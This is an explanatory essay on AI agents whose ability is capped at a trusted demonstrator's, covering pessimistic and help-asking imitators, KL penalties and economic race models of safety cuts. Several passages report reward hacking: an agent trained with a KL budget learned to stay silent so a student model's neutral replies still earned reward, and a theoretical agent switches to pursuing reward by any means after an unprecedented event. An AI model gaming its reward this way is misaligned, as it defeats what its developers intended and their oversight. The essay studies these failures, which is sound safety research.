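# Competitive pressure on AI agents limited to their demonstrators' ability

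## How agents learn from a demonstrator, and what limits their ability

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions towards some end, such as fixing faults in software, with little step-by-step direction. Some proposed designs for safe agents tie the agent's ability to that of a demonstrator, which is a person or a program that the agent's operators already trust. The agent learns from the demonstrator's actions or asks for them. Such a capped agent should do about as well as its best demonstrator. Developers train an uncapped agent to get results by any effective means, so its ability isn't tied to a demonstrator's, and it can outdo every human at some tasks.

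Suppose a software firm can buy either a capped agent, which is limited to its demonstrators' ability, or an uncapped one. The capped agent writes code as well as the firm's best engineer, at any hour and in as many copies as the firm will pay for. The uncapped agent writes better code than any engineer the firm has employed, but its maker cannot rule out that it will do serious harm in a way nobody foresaw. If the firm stays with the capped agent while its rivals buy the uncapped one, it gives up the better code they get. This kind of loss is usually called the safety tax, or alignment tax, which is the ability, money or time given up to make a system safer. Whether firms and armed forces would accept it depends partly on its size, which depends on how capped agents work.

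The tax can reduce an agent's competitiveness in performance, cost or date, which Kokotajlo (2020) distinguishes in *Three kinds of competitiveness*. A system is performance-competitive to the extent that it does the relevant tasks as well as its rivals, cost-competitive to the extent that it costs no more to build and run, and date-competitive to the extent that developers can have it ready as soon. Which kind matters most depends on the contest. If the first project past some threshold gains a decisive lead, a system that arrives 100 days late loses, even if it is twice as capable at half the price. In an economy that AI transforms over several decades, performance and cost matter a great deal and the date hardly matters. For the software firm, a capped agent would perform less well than an uncapped one. It might also cost more, if the best engineer has to stay on call to answer its questions.

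### Imitation and reward

The difference between the agents comes from two training methods. In imitation learning, the developer trains a system to act like its demonstrators, using data that pairs situations with what a demonstrator did in them. The system learns to predict the next action and then takes it. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards results. The system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards whatever earned more. Because the reward doesn't depend on how a person would have done the job, reinforcement learning can find methods no demonstrator used, including ones nobody wanted.

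A plain imitator's small mistakes lead it into situations its demonstrator never met, where it has less to guide it and makes more mistakes. In one of the older theoretical results, the bound on an imitator's errors grows with the square of the number of steps in the task. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) point out in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that all earlier theory relied on environments that restart, as when a driving agent gets a new car after every crash. A sales agent cannot restart its relationship with a real client. So an imitator with no further safeguards may fall short of its demonstrator, while a reinforcement learner may exceed the demonstrator's ability in ways its developers did not choose. The designs below try to guarantee the demonstrator's level of performance without unwelcome surprises.

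### The pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) presents the most fully worked design. The agent is a reinforcement learner, so it plans to collect rewards, but it plans for the worst case. A demonstrator, whom Cohen and Hutter call a "mentor", can act in its place.

At each step the agent takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A world-model is a hypothesis that assigns a probability to each possible observation and reward, given the history so far and a proposed action. The agent starts with a long list of world-models, possibly every one that a computer could run, and gives each a prior weight, with the weights summing to 1. After every step it applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each model's weight by the probability the model assigned to what happened, then rescaling the weights to sum to 1.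 The new weights are the posterior, the agent's current degree of belief in each model.

Next the agent ranks the models by posterior weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds a number β, which the designers set between 0 and 1. At β = 0.95, it keeps the most credible models covering 95% of its belief and ignores the rest. For each available policy (a complete rule for choosing actions), it finds the lowest value that any model in the set predicts. Value means expected future reward, with later rewards counting for less. The agent follows the policy whose lowest value is highest. Raising β adds models to the set, so the agent considers more ways a plan could go wrong.

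In an invented example, three models have weights of 0.70, 0.26 and 0.04, and with β at 0.95, the set contains the first two. Rewriting a payments program from scratch has a value of 0.9 under the first model and 0 under the second, in which the rewrite loses customers' money. Patching the program has values of 0.6 and 0.5 respectively. An agent that maximised average value would rewrite the program, because the first two models contribute 0.63 to the average for rewriting (0.70 × 0.9) and 0.55 to the average for patching (0.70 × 0.6 + 0.26 × 0.5), and the third model has too little weight to change the order. The pessimistic agent patches the program, because it compares each option's lowest value in the set, which is 0 for rewriting and 0.5 for patching.

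Left to itself, such an agent would rarely try anything new and so would learn little, so it relies on the demonstrator to explore. Alongside its world-models, the agent keeps a posterior over demonstrator-models, which are hypotheses about how the demonstrator acts. At each step it draws one world-model and one demonstrator-model at random, in proportion to their weights, and calculates the value the demonstrator would achieve if both were true. If that value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, the demonstrator chooses the action. In the payments case, suppose the agent draws the first world-model and a demonstrator-model that would achieve 0.8 there. The agent's worst-case value is 0.5, so it hands over control if the margin is below 0.3. If the margin is spread evenly between 0 and 2, as in Cohen and Hutter's example, that happens 15% of the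 time. The agent also hands over control whenever its worst-case value is zero, meaning that every plan available to it fails completely under some credible model.

Two results have been proved on the assumption that the agent's models include both the true world and the true demonstrator. First, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy in the long run approaches at least the value of the demonstrator's policy, which is called the performance floor. Second, also with probability 1, the chance that the agent calls on the demonstrator falls to zero, so the engineer who trains it need not remain available forever. Both results concern the limit and don't specify how long the agent takes to get there.

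The remaining result, on safety, applies to any event that has never happened, such as the deletion of all of a bank's records. The probability that the agent will never cause the event's first occurrence approaches 1 as β approaches 1. The designers do not have to describe the event, or even to have thought of it, as long as a program within certain limits of time and memory could recognise it.

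The proof uses a twin of the true world-model that makes the same predictions until the event happens and predicts zero reward from then on. Until the event happens, observations can't distinguish the two models, so the twin's weight stays at a fixed fraction of the true model's. If β is high enough, the twin remains in the agent's set of world-models. Every plan that causes the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either chooses another plan or hands over to the demonstrator.

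This protection requires the agent to be very pessimistic. The theorem proves that the chance of failure is at most (1 − β) divided by the twin's prior weight. If that weight is one in a thousand, the designers need β = 0.99999 to hold the chance of failure to 1%, and on a list of all computable worlds the weight would be far smaller. As a partial remedy, Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the demonstrator take all the actions for a long opening period, so that the agent starts work with much more of its belief on the truth. The protection also depends on the demonstrator, because the theorem does not rule out the agent deleting the records if the engineer would delete them.

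### A floor without a ceiling

The performance theorem sets a lower bound on the agent's value but no upper bound. Cohen and Hutter illustrate this with an example that has two actions, heads and tails. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 1/2. The demonstrator chooses by flipping a fair coin, so its average reward is 3/4.

By the floor, the agent's long-run value is at least 3/4. Once the agent has almost stopped asking for help, it follows a definite plan rather than flipping coins, and at every late stage that plan must be worth at least 3/4 from then on. Suppose the agent plays tails. Alternating tails and heads from there is worth less than 3/4, because the tails comes first and earlier rewards count for more. If each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the step before, the alternating sequence is worth about 0.737. To reach 3/4, the agent has to play more heads than tails within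 a limited number of steps, and the same holds after every later tails. Its long-run share of heads therefore stays above one half, whatever the value of β.

So the agent provably beats its demonstrator, but the proven gain is small. With the same discounting, the formula in the proof guarantees that the agent plays heads about 51 times in every 100, for an average reward of about 0.755, compared with 1 for perfect play. An agent that had seen both actions rewarded many times would very probably play heads nearly every time, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

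The agent in the example does better by choosing more often something that the demonstrator already does half the time, and a very pessimistic agent's gains are likely to come in the same way. Cohen and Hutter prove in a corollary that as β approaches 1, so does the probability that the agent never takes an action its demonstrator would never take. The corollary does not rule out actions that the demonstrator might take rarely. Still, it suggests that the software firm would be buying an agent that could do every day what the best engineer does on good days, but would not adopt a technique that the engineer would never use. The agent's value to the firm depends on how uneven the engineer's work is, and on how much of the uncapped agent's advantage comes from techniques that no engineer uses.

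The only stronger guarantee that anyone had proved for agents in general environments was asymptotic optimality, which turns out to be dangerous. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in any computable environment, its value eventually approaches the best achievable from its situation at the time. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that such an agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1, assuming only that no course of action in the true environment gives near-maximal reward forever.

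An asymptotically optimal agent must keep trying every course of action forever. Suppose it gave up on one after a finite number of tries. It would then fail in a world that has looked exactly like its own so far, but where one more try brings maximal reward forever, and the guarantee of optimality covers that world too. If any action has even a small chance ε of destroying the agent each time, the probability of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero. The agent escapes this only if destruction becomes permanently out of its reach, which for a capable agent in the real world would mean losing much of its power. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from a great enough height. He never found out, but an asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to settle the question.

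This result rules out a safe agent that is guaranteed to reach the optimum everywhere, but it does not prove that every agent better than its demonstrator is unsafe. The range between the demonstrator's level and that optimum is wide, and few theorems cover it. Cohen and colleagues describe another agent, Mentee, which hands control to a demonstrator when it expects to learn a lot from watching. Mentee has the same kind of lower bound on performance, and it outperformed a weak demonstrator in a small simulated environment.

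Cohen and Hutter argue only informally that their agent would outperform a human demonstrator. With zero pessimism, the agent would be close to optimal, which people are not. Unless performance drops sharply as pessimism rises, they expect more pessimistic agents "to still modestly exceed a human mentor". They also hope the agent will significantly outperform some demonstrators, and concede that its main advantage over plain imitation depends on this. To gauge the likely margin, they ask how often people fail to exploit patterns that are 99% likely to be real given the evidence they have, and tentatively answer that this happens very often. They ran no experiments with people, and their argument gives no numerical estimate of the margin. A buyer would therefore get an agent that is proven to at least match its demonstrator and would probably do modestly better, though that improvement is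 unproven.

### Imitators that ask for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, by Cohen and colleagues, presents an imitator that receives no rewards. It keeps a posterior over models of the demonstrator and uses only the leading ones, with a cut-off that depends on a number α set by the designers. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading model gives that action. When these models differ, the lowest probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to act. For example, if one model gives actions A and B probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives 0.5 and 0.5, the imitator takes A with probability 0.5, takes B with probability 0.3, and asks with probability 0.2. It learns online, meaning while it acts, with no separate training phase and no restarts.

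With high probability, the true model of the demonstrator stays among the leading ones for the imitator's whole lifetime. As long as it does, the imitator's choices converge on the demonstrator's, and it asks for help less and less often. An event that would be very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge is also unlikely with the imitator in charge, although the proven bound on the imitator's probability falls much more slowly than the demonstrator's probability. These guarantees hold only if the designers choose α well and the list of models includes the true demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues accept that in many real settings the list will not include it, because no computer model of a person is exact.

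In an example of the design, a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each client wants features such as a vegetarian menu or a Michelin star to appear with a particular frequency over time, and leaves if they can tell that the mix is wrong. The imitator starts with about half a million hypotheses about how the travel agent chooses. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left. A client wants a recommendation in only three of every eight steps, so the imitator asked about 4 questions per 100 recommendations.

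This agent is capped in the strictest sense. In the coin game, it would learn to flip a fair coin and would average 3/4 forever, because it learns to copy the demonstrator regardless of the size of the reward. In practice the cap is less exact, since trained imitators have beaten their demonstrators in some experiments. Other designs follow the demonstrator less closely. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes an agent that follows an ordinary learning algorithm in situations close to ones it has already asked about, and asks for help in all others. Its safety target is to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the demonstrator would.

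### Tying a reward-seeker to an imitator

A developer might try an easier approach, which is to train an agent with rewards but penalise it for straying from an imitation of trusted people. AI companies already do something similar. They first train a language model to predict human text, then train it further with rewards while a penalty keeps it close to the original predictor. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much evidence, on average, the agent's actions would give an observer that they came from the agent and not from the predictor.

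In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024, published at a conference in 2025), Cohen, Hutter and colleagues show that a KL limit can fail to tie an agent to its demonstrator. A limit measured against the demonstrator itself would work, because an agent within any finite limit can never do what the demonstrator would never do. The limit can fail when it is measured against a Bayesian imitator, which takes a weighted average of all its models of the demonstrator.

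For every demonstrator-model there is another that behaves identically until some simple, unprecedented event occurs, and then switches to pursuing reward by any means. Data from before the event cannot distinguish the two, so the imitator has to assign the second model some probability. That probability depends on the length of the extra program that describes the switch, not on how many human actions the imitator has seen. When the event occurs, a reward-seeking agent can make the switch with a one-time increase in its divergence from the imitator, and then continue with little further increase. The pessimistic agent is safe because its most alarming credible model is enough to rule out an action. A Bayesian imitator only averages over its models, so even a small weight on the second model is enough for a reward-seeking agent to make the switch.

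More training data barely helps. The agent then has to wait for a more complex event, but the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions however much data their developers collect.

They also tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an openly available language model. They trained an agent to write a teacher's side of a conversation while the original model wrote the student's, and rewarded the agent when the student's replies sounded positive. The agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of information) for the whole conversation. An empty student reply counted as neutral and scored half marks. With the larger budget, the agent learned to say nothing, so the student said nothing either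 and the agent received half marks each time. With the smaller budget, it did the same less consistently. When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts, it preferred the original model's teacher to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time. A budget of 10 nats is enough to make certain a behavior that the original model would show in about one in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 human conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence.

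The harm here was trivial, and the researchers acknowledge that current systems are too weak to show the full failure the theory describes. The theory also concerns an idealised predictor that no one can build. The result still matters for capped agents, because a product is not necessarily capped just because it began as an imitation of people and its maker penalised it for drifting away.

Cohen and colleagues propose measuring the penalty against the imitator that asks for help. That imitator never gives an action more probability than the true demonstrator would, as long as the true model stays among its leading ones, so an agent that keeps within the budget is at least as close to the demonstrator as the budget requires. A larger budget lets the agent depart further from the demonstrator. At 10 nats, the agent could regularly do something its demonstrator would manage once in 22,000 attempts,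 which may be far above the demonstrator's usual standard. The researchers describe their aim as "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" and say they have no way to reach the very best performance.

### Whether imitators are safe

Accepting a cap on an agent's ability makes sense only if the capped agent is safer. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (*AI Magazine*, 2025), Cohen and Hutter argue that agents that imitate humans are probably safe. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who gained it would accept human extinction. An agent that took control and then let everyone die would be a very poor imitation of a person in both respects. An advanced imitator is a good imitation, so it probably would not do this. Anyone who expects otherwise needs to explain carefully how the imitation would go wrong.

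Krueger (2019) argues in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that because human decisions come from planning, a system that learns to imitate them well should recover something like a planning process. As Cohen and Hutter reconstruct the worry, "achieve this goal in the best possible way" is often a simpler description than "achieve this goal as a human would". A learner that favours simple explanations might therefore settle on the first description and, in a new situation, plan without human limits. An imitator that made this mistake could exceed its demonstrator's ability, so the objection bears on ability as well as safety.

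They reply that a learner has to explain all of its data, and that it is simpler to suppose people act like people in every situation than to suppose they act like perfect planners in a few special ones. The data also contains no examples of perfect planning. Even very thorough human work, such as agonising for hours over the wording of a paper, looks nothing like seizing control of the world to make sure of a result.

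The reply is convincing for an imitator that acts alone. A Bayesian imitator always leaves some probability for simple, inhuman behaviour, but that probability is small, so the imitator by itself will seldom act on it. The danger arises when someone adds a reward-seeking agent that searches for such behaviour. The argument therefore covers a product that only imitates, but offers little reassurance about one that starts as an imitator and is then trained for results. The title's "probably" is also too weak for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

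### Why no strict design is for sale

The theorems describe agents that nobody can run at a useful scale. The pessimistic agent must update its belief in every world-model in a vast class, then search all policies for the one with the best worst-case performance. Cohen and Hutter say this is tractable only when the class is very simple. They hope workable approximations will keep the guarantees but have not shown that any does.

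The imitator that asks for help faces the same difficulty. Cohen and colleagues say that how to approximate it tractably is an open question, and they knew of no state-of-the-art language model trained on its principle. One possible approximation is to train several models and have the system ask for help whenever they disagree. The researchers are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophe is possible, unless there is strong reason to think the models together cover every important hypothesis.

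Even a workable version might require many questions and a lot of computation. In the online discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, which announced the imitator, one commenter argued that the number of questions could grow in inverse proportion to the prior weight of the correct demonstrator-model, which might be astronomically small. The post's author agreed that the worst case was at least that bad but thought it far-fetched in the real world, where a little data should quickly eliminate most wrong models. Another worry in the same exchange was that efficient algorithms probably run one hypothesis most of the time, so a system that must run many would multiply the computation needed for every decision.

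Kokotajlo once guessed that a looser scheme, which trains AIs to imitate humans and then scales them up, would be fairly competitive on date and less so on cost and performance. The strict designs do worse because they fail on date, and nobody can yet measure their cost or performance. No vendor sells a strictly capped agent, so no firm or army has had the chance to adopt or refuse one. Evidence about what buyers would do has to come from products and industries that are only partly similar.

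## The view that stronger agents will displace capped ones

Researchers who expect capped agents to be displaced argue that agents trained for results will become better than agents that copy people, and that anyone who goes without the better agents will lose out to competitors. Both claims predate the designs that strictly cap agents, so the arguments for them concern imitation and restraint in general.

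### Imitation as a stepping stone

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) made the first claim while proposing reward modelling, in which a system learns from users' feedback what they want and reinforcement learning then trains an agent to achieve it. They wanted any alignment method to be "economical", with no safety tax, meaning that an aligned agent should cost no more and perform no worse than an agent trained in other ways. Otherwise, developers have a reason to build unaligned agents.

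Imitation has several limitations. The data has to come from experts at the task, whereas non-experts can often give feedback. Much skilled work also isn't visible in a person's actions. An expert may solve a problem by drawing an analogy with another field, for example, and a record of what they typed won't show it. An imitator also has to maintain its quality in new situations, and a learned reward may carry over to those more easily than learned behaviour does.

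The limit on performance matters most here. Even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source, and imitators that beat people typically do so by carrying out human sequences of actions faster and more consistently. Cohen and Hutter's theorems suggest a similarly modest gain for a very pessimistic agent. Reward modelling escapes the limit if judging a result is easier than producing it, as Leike and colleagues assume it is for many tasks. For example, a user who cannot do a backflip can still recognise one. Leike and colleagues also want agents to find moves like the 37th in one of the games played by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which no human would have recommended and which changed the course of the game.

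They concluded that imitation was unlikely to stay competitive in the longer term but might serve as a "stepping stone", with imitators working as research assistants on the alignment of stronger agents. This is a judgement, and they gave no date for it. It also compares imitation with reward modelling, another method that is meant to be safe. If reward modelling works, nobody needs a cap, so a firm that considers a capped agent presumably doubts that it works.

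### Tools and agents

The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues against a different kind of restraint, limiting AIs to being tools. A tool AI answers questions and lets people act on the answers, as a map service suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. Gwern expects agents to displace such tools for two reasons, one economic and one about learning.

The economic reason is that people are slow. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, better software can at most double its speed. As programs improve, people also start to make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the programs did most of the playing, and the humans picked among their suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly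 decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, says AI companies try to make their systems act independently because it makes business sense and users want it.

This argument applies to a capped agent only while it is asking for help, because it otherwise acts on its own. Agents with the strict designs ask for help less and less often.

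Gwern's argument about learning is the more serious one for capped agents. AlphaGo first learned to predict human players' moves, then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself, partly because it could explore positions absent from the human games. Human records also have gaps because experts avoid the worst mistakes. An agent that is free to act can always choose not to, so with enough data the best agent should never do worse than the best tool. The same reasoning favours uncapped agents, which can copy the demonstrator whenever they find nothing better.

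Gwern concedes that reinforcement learning is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch and can take far more computation, but expects the gap to grow as hardware improves and tasks become harder and more valuable. This argument covers ability but not harm, which a buyer will also consider. Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worry about many systems failing together could slow or even stop adoption, but insists that "the pressure will always be there". The essay's reading list includes an opposing view from Eric Drexler, who argued in 2019 that narrow tools would win out economically.

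### Why each firm cuts safety

A firm might fear the stronger agent and still use it. Race models explain why. In these models, developers competing for a prize trade safety against speed or performance. Later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013).

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and each chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. Enmity, e, measures how bad it is to lose, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

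In an example with μ = 1 and e = 1, two firms compete without knowing their own or each other's capability. If both choose full safety, each has a 50% chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If firm A alone cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5%, which more than makes up for the added one-in-ten risk.

| Safety of A and B | A's chance of winning | A expects | B expects | Chance of disaster |
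|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 0.9 and 1 | 59.5% | 0.54 | 0.41 | 6% |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 50% | 0.45 | 0.45 | 10% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |

Firm B can recover its chances by cutting safety too, which leaves both firms worse off than when they started. Both keep cutting until safety reaches 0.5, where neither gains by changing its choice alone. Each then expects half of what it would have had if both had stayed safe.

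When n teams know nothing about any team's capability, including their own, equilibrium safety is μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Five firms in the same position would choose 0.2, for an 80% chance of disaster. Two firms that minded losing only half as much as a disaster (e = 0.5) would choose full safety. In the two-firm example, the average chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds when the firms learn their own capabilities, whether or not they also learn each other's. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e, so at e = 1 a firm that is 0.3 ahead would choose safety of 0.3.

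Sharing the prize reduces the danger, because the danger depends on how bad it is to lose. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge to the game, under which the winner gives part of any enormous profits to good causes. If the firms pledge half the prize and regard the donation as 40% as bad as a disaster, enmity falls to 62.5% of its earlier value, and the leader in the last example raises its safety from 0.3 to 0.48. The pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs.

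Recent papers describe this competitive pressure more starkly. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), rivals reduce alignment work to the lowest workable level because it slows the growth of capability. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that fear of a catastrophe won't deter anyone from deploying, however large the catastrophe, because it enters every player's payoff in the same way and cancels out of the choice between waiting and deploying. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats underinvestment in safety as a familiar result and focuses on its size.

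### When better performance makes safety dearer

In Armstrong and colleagues' game, full safety costs the same whatever a team's capability. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let the cost rise with performance. Each firm buys computing power and divides it between performance (p) and safety (s):

p = B · Xₚ^β

s = A · Xₛ^α · p^(−θ)

Xₚ and Xₛ are the amounts of computing used for performance and safety. A and B measure how productive that computing is, and α and β measure how fast the results grow as more is used. Safety, s, is the odds of not causing a disaster, so s = 9 means nine to one, or a 90% chance of avoiding one. The parameter θ sets the safety tax. When θ is positive, every gain in performance reduces safety unless the firm also uses more computing for safety.

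With α and β at 0.5 and θ at 1, a firm needs four times the computing to double its performance. Doubling performance also halves the odds of safety, which would lower a 90% probability of safety to about 82%. To restore the original odds, the firm has to quadruple its safety computing. At θ = 2, it would need sixteen times the original amount. A firm's chance of winning the prize is its share of all firms' total performance, while a disaster harms everyone. A firm that moves computing from safety to performance therefore raises its own chance of winning, while its rivals bear part of the added risk.

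Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper computing makes disaster more likely whenever θ is greater than α/β. But they also find that if one firm gets computing so cheaply that its rivals can barely compete, it shifts resources to safety and the chance of disaster approaches zero. A smaller subsidy can do harm. The shift to safety depends on the prize being fixed, because a leader that profits from each further gain in performance has less reason to make it. These findings are regularities across equilibria computed for many sets of values, not theorems.

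The tax can also be small or even negative. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people will buy unless they are both capable and safe. In a market like that, competition would favour the safer product.

### When firms stop together

In these games each firm makes its choices once, so it can't respond to a rival. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that observe each other over time. Each advances its technology until it decides to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. A disaster would end both firms' profits forever. The risk of one depends on how advanced the leader is and exists only while the leader is still advancing.

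If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race ends by a definite point in every equilibrium. A firm whose rival has stopped gains by continuing only while the growth rate of its profits exceeds the rate of disaster. If another month of work adds 3% to profits and carries a 2% risk of disaster, the firm continues; once the risk passes 3%, it stops. Beyond that point, each firm wants to stop provided the other does, and a firm that stops knows its rival will see this and stop too. The race still goes at least as far as a monopolist would take the technology.

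A rival's delay in noticing that a firm has stopped can undo this, because the firm loses ground in the meantime and the danger continues. If the delay is too long, racing forever also becomes an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain. In one illustration, the danger is great enough that a continued race would bring disaster after one unit of time on average, and the average delay has to exceed 15 units for racing forever to become an equilibrium.

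Distrust does more damage, as when each firm suspects that its rival is irrational and will never stop. In the same illustration, with an average delay of two units, every equilibrium ends in disaster if the firms give each other less than about a 9% chance of being rational. Between 9% and about 17%, they may stop at once or race forever. At 50%, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4%. Faster news isn't always better, because it also makes firms more willing to wait for proof that the rival has stopped. These values are illustrative, and the firms would need more trust if the risk of disaster were lower.

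The result also depends on the danger ending when the firms stop. If some risk remains after everyone has stopped, a firm weighs its gains only against the risk it would add by continuing. A high background risk then prolongs the race, because the firms have little to lose by continuing.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, allow firms to speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Meanwhile safety research advances steadily at a speed g, a fraction of the firms' top speed of 1, and disaster threatens only when the leading firm is ahead of it. "Pacing" means keeping level with safety research. Let α now be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. The outcome depends on a single measure of the danger of racing, the effective hazard:

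- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the extra growth from racing together is worth the risk. The firms race, and no equilibrium of the kind studied keeps them pacing forever.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Each firm paces if it expects its rival to, and races otherwise.
- Above (1 − g)α, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that always races. Pacing is still an equilibrium and racing isn't.

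With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Under pacing, a firm that is behind always develops at full speed. The leader waits only if its rival and safety research are close enough behind to make waiting worthwhile.

Hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. If a model becomes visible only when its maker deploys it, a firm can race in secret until then. With a delay of a year and safety research moving at half the firms' top speed, a firm that does this gains half a year's progress before its rival can react, and it keeps that lead. Whatever the delay, firms don't pace at low hazard, and pacing lasts at high hazard. In the middle range, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough, provided the hazard can never rise above the range's upper boundary.

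These results qualify the claim that competition always punishes restraint, and they conflict with the claim that the size of the catastrophe is irrelevant. In Fudenberg and Koh's games, a firm that slows down can lead its rival to slow down too, which lowers the risk for both, so greater danger favours stopping. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly uses a game between a frontrunner and one rival to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. But the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's games agree on how dangerous the technology is. A firm that thinks the danger is small will act as if the danger were in the lowest range, and its rivals will have to take that into account.

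### A ceiling instead of a speed

The firms in these models choose how fast to go or how much to spend on safety. A firm with a capped agent instead accepts a fixed ceiling, and it gives up more as its rivals improve. Under Jensen and colleagues' rule for winning, a firm that stays at a performance of 1 has a 50% chance against a rival at 1, 33% against a rival at 2, 20% at 4 and 11% at 8. The firm can look for a better demonstrator, but its agent cannot surpass the best one, however much the firm spends.

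Suppose, using Armstrong and colleagues' payoffs, that two firms have perfectly safe capped agents and one considers switching to an uncapped agent with a 5% risk of disaster. If losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster (e = 1), the firm does better by switching once the uncapped agent would win more than about 53% of the time. Early on, when the uncapped agent is only slightly better, the firm may well keep the capped one. Later the uncapped agent wins every time, and the firm will keep the capped one only if losing is at most a tenth as bad as a disaster (e ≤ 0.1). Once one firm has switched, the other does better by following. The basic conclusion of the race models therefore still holds, and the problem is more severe because the pressure to abandon a capped agent increases with time. Sharing the prize still helps, but the firms would have to share nearly all of it.

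A firm with a wide lead can put more effort into safety and still stay ahead. This result is less reassuring for a firm with capped agents, because its lead lasts only until rivals reach the level of its demonstrators.

*Racing to Ruin* comes closest to describing a ceiling, since a firm that stops in its model keeps its technology at a fixed level forever. If the risk of going beyond human ability already outweighs the profit, a firm that stops at the human level can expect its rival to stop too. Otherwise, the rival continues alone and keeps the advantage. Even then, stopping first is sometimes the better choice. When profits depend steeply on relative position, one firm stops early and accepts second place in some of Fudenberg and Koh's equilibria, because continuing would only lead its rival to go further and prolong the danger. A capped firm might survive in that position, with lower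 profits than the leader.

Firms that pace keep improving their agents as fast as safety research allows. Their restraint would therefore protect the market for capped agents only until that research made agents above the human level safe enough.

Restraint also requires firms to know whether their rivals' agents are capped, which is hard to tell because a product that began as an imitator may no longer be one. The problem is worse among buyers than among developers. Two developers may be able to watch each other, but a firm choosing software has many competitors, knows little about the agents they use, and has little reason to expect them to give up a better agent just because it did.

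## The view that human-level agents can pay their way

If a capped agent works as well as a skilled employee and costs far less, a firm may profit from using it even if stronger agents exist. The economist Robin Hanson, the engineer Eric Drexler, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have each made part of this argument. None of them was writing about strictly capped agents, so their arguments apply only in part.

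### Copies of the best worker

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes an economy run by brain emulations, or "ems". An em is a computer model of one person's brain, with that person's skills and habits. Like a capped agent, it starts with the ability of a particular human.

Much of an em's economic value comes from copying. A firm trains one em for a job and then makes as many copies as it wants, so it pays for the training only once. Gizmodo quotes Hanson's example of a good lawyer who becomes a billion good lawyers, where the first em is made from the human best suited to the work. In Hanson's scenario, most wages go to copies of the 1,000 most productive people, and competition pushes almost all wages to within about a factor of four of what it costs to run an em, so a buyer gets an outstanding lawyer's work for a price near the cost of the computing.

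Working hours add to the saving. A person who works 40 hours a week covers less than a quarter of the week's 168 hours, so a firm needs at least five people to staff a post around the clock. Ordinary software doesn't tire, and although ems tire as people do, a firm can make a fresh copy at the start of each working day and end it when the work is done. Hanson estimates that using fresh copies cuts costs by a factor of two or three, although the firm loses whatever each copy learned.

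Hanson also expects the cost of running an em to rise in proportion to its speed, over a very wide range of speeds. An em running ten times as fast costs ten times as much per hour but finishes in a tenth of the time, so the buyer gets the same work sooner for the same money. An agent with capped ability can still be sped up in this way, because it makes the decisions its demonstrator would make, only faster. It loses some of the speed advantage whenever it has to wait for a human to answer a question.

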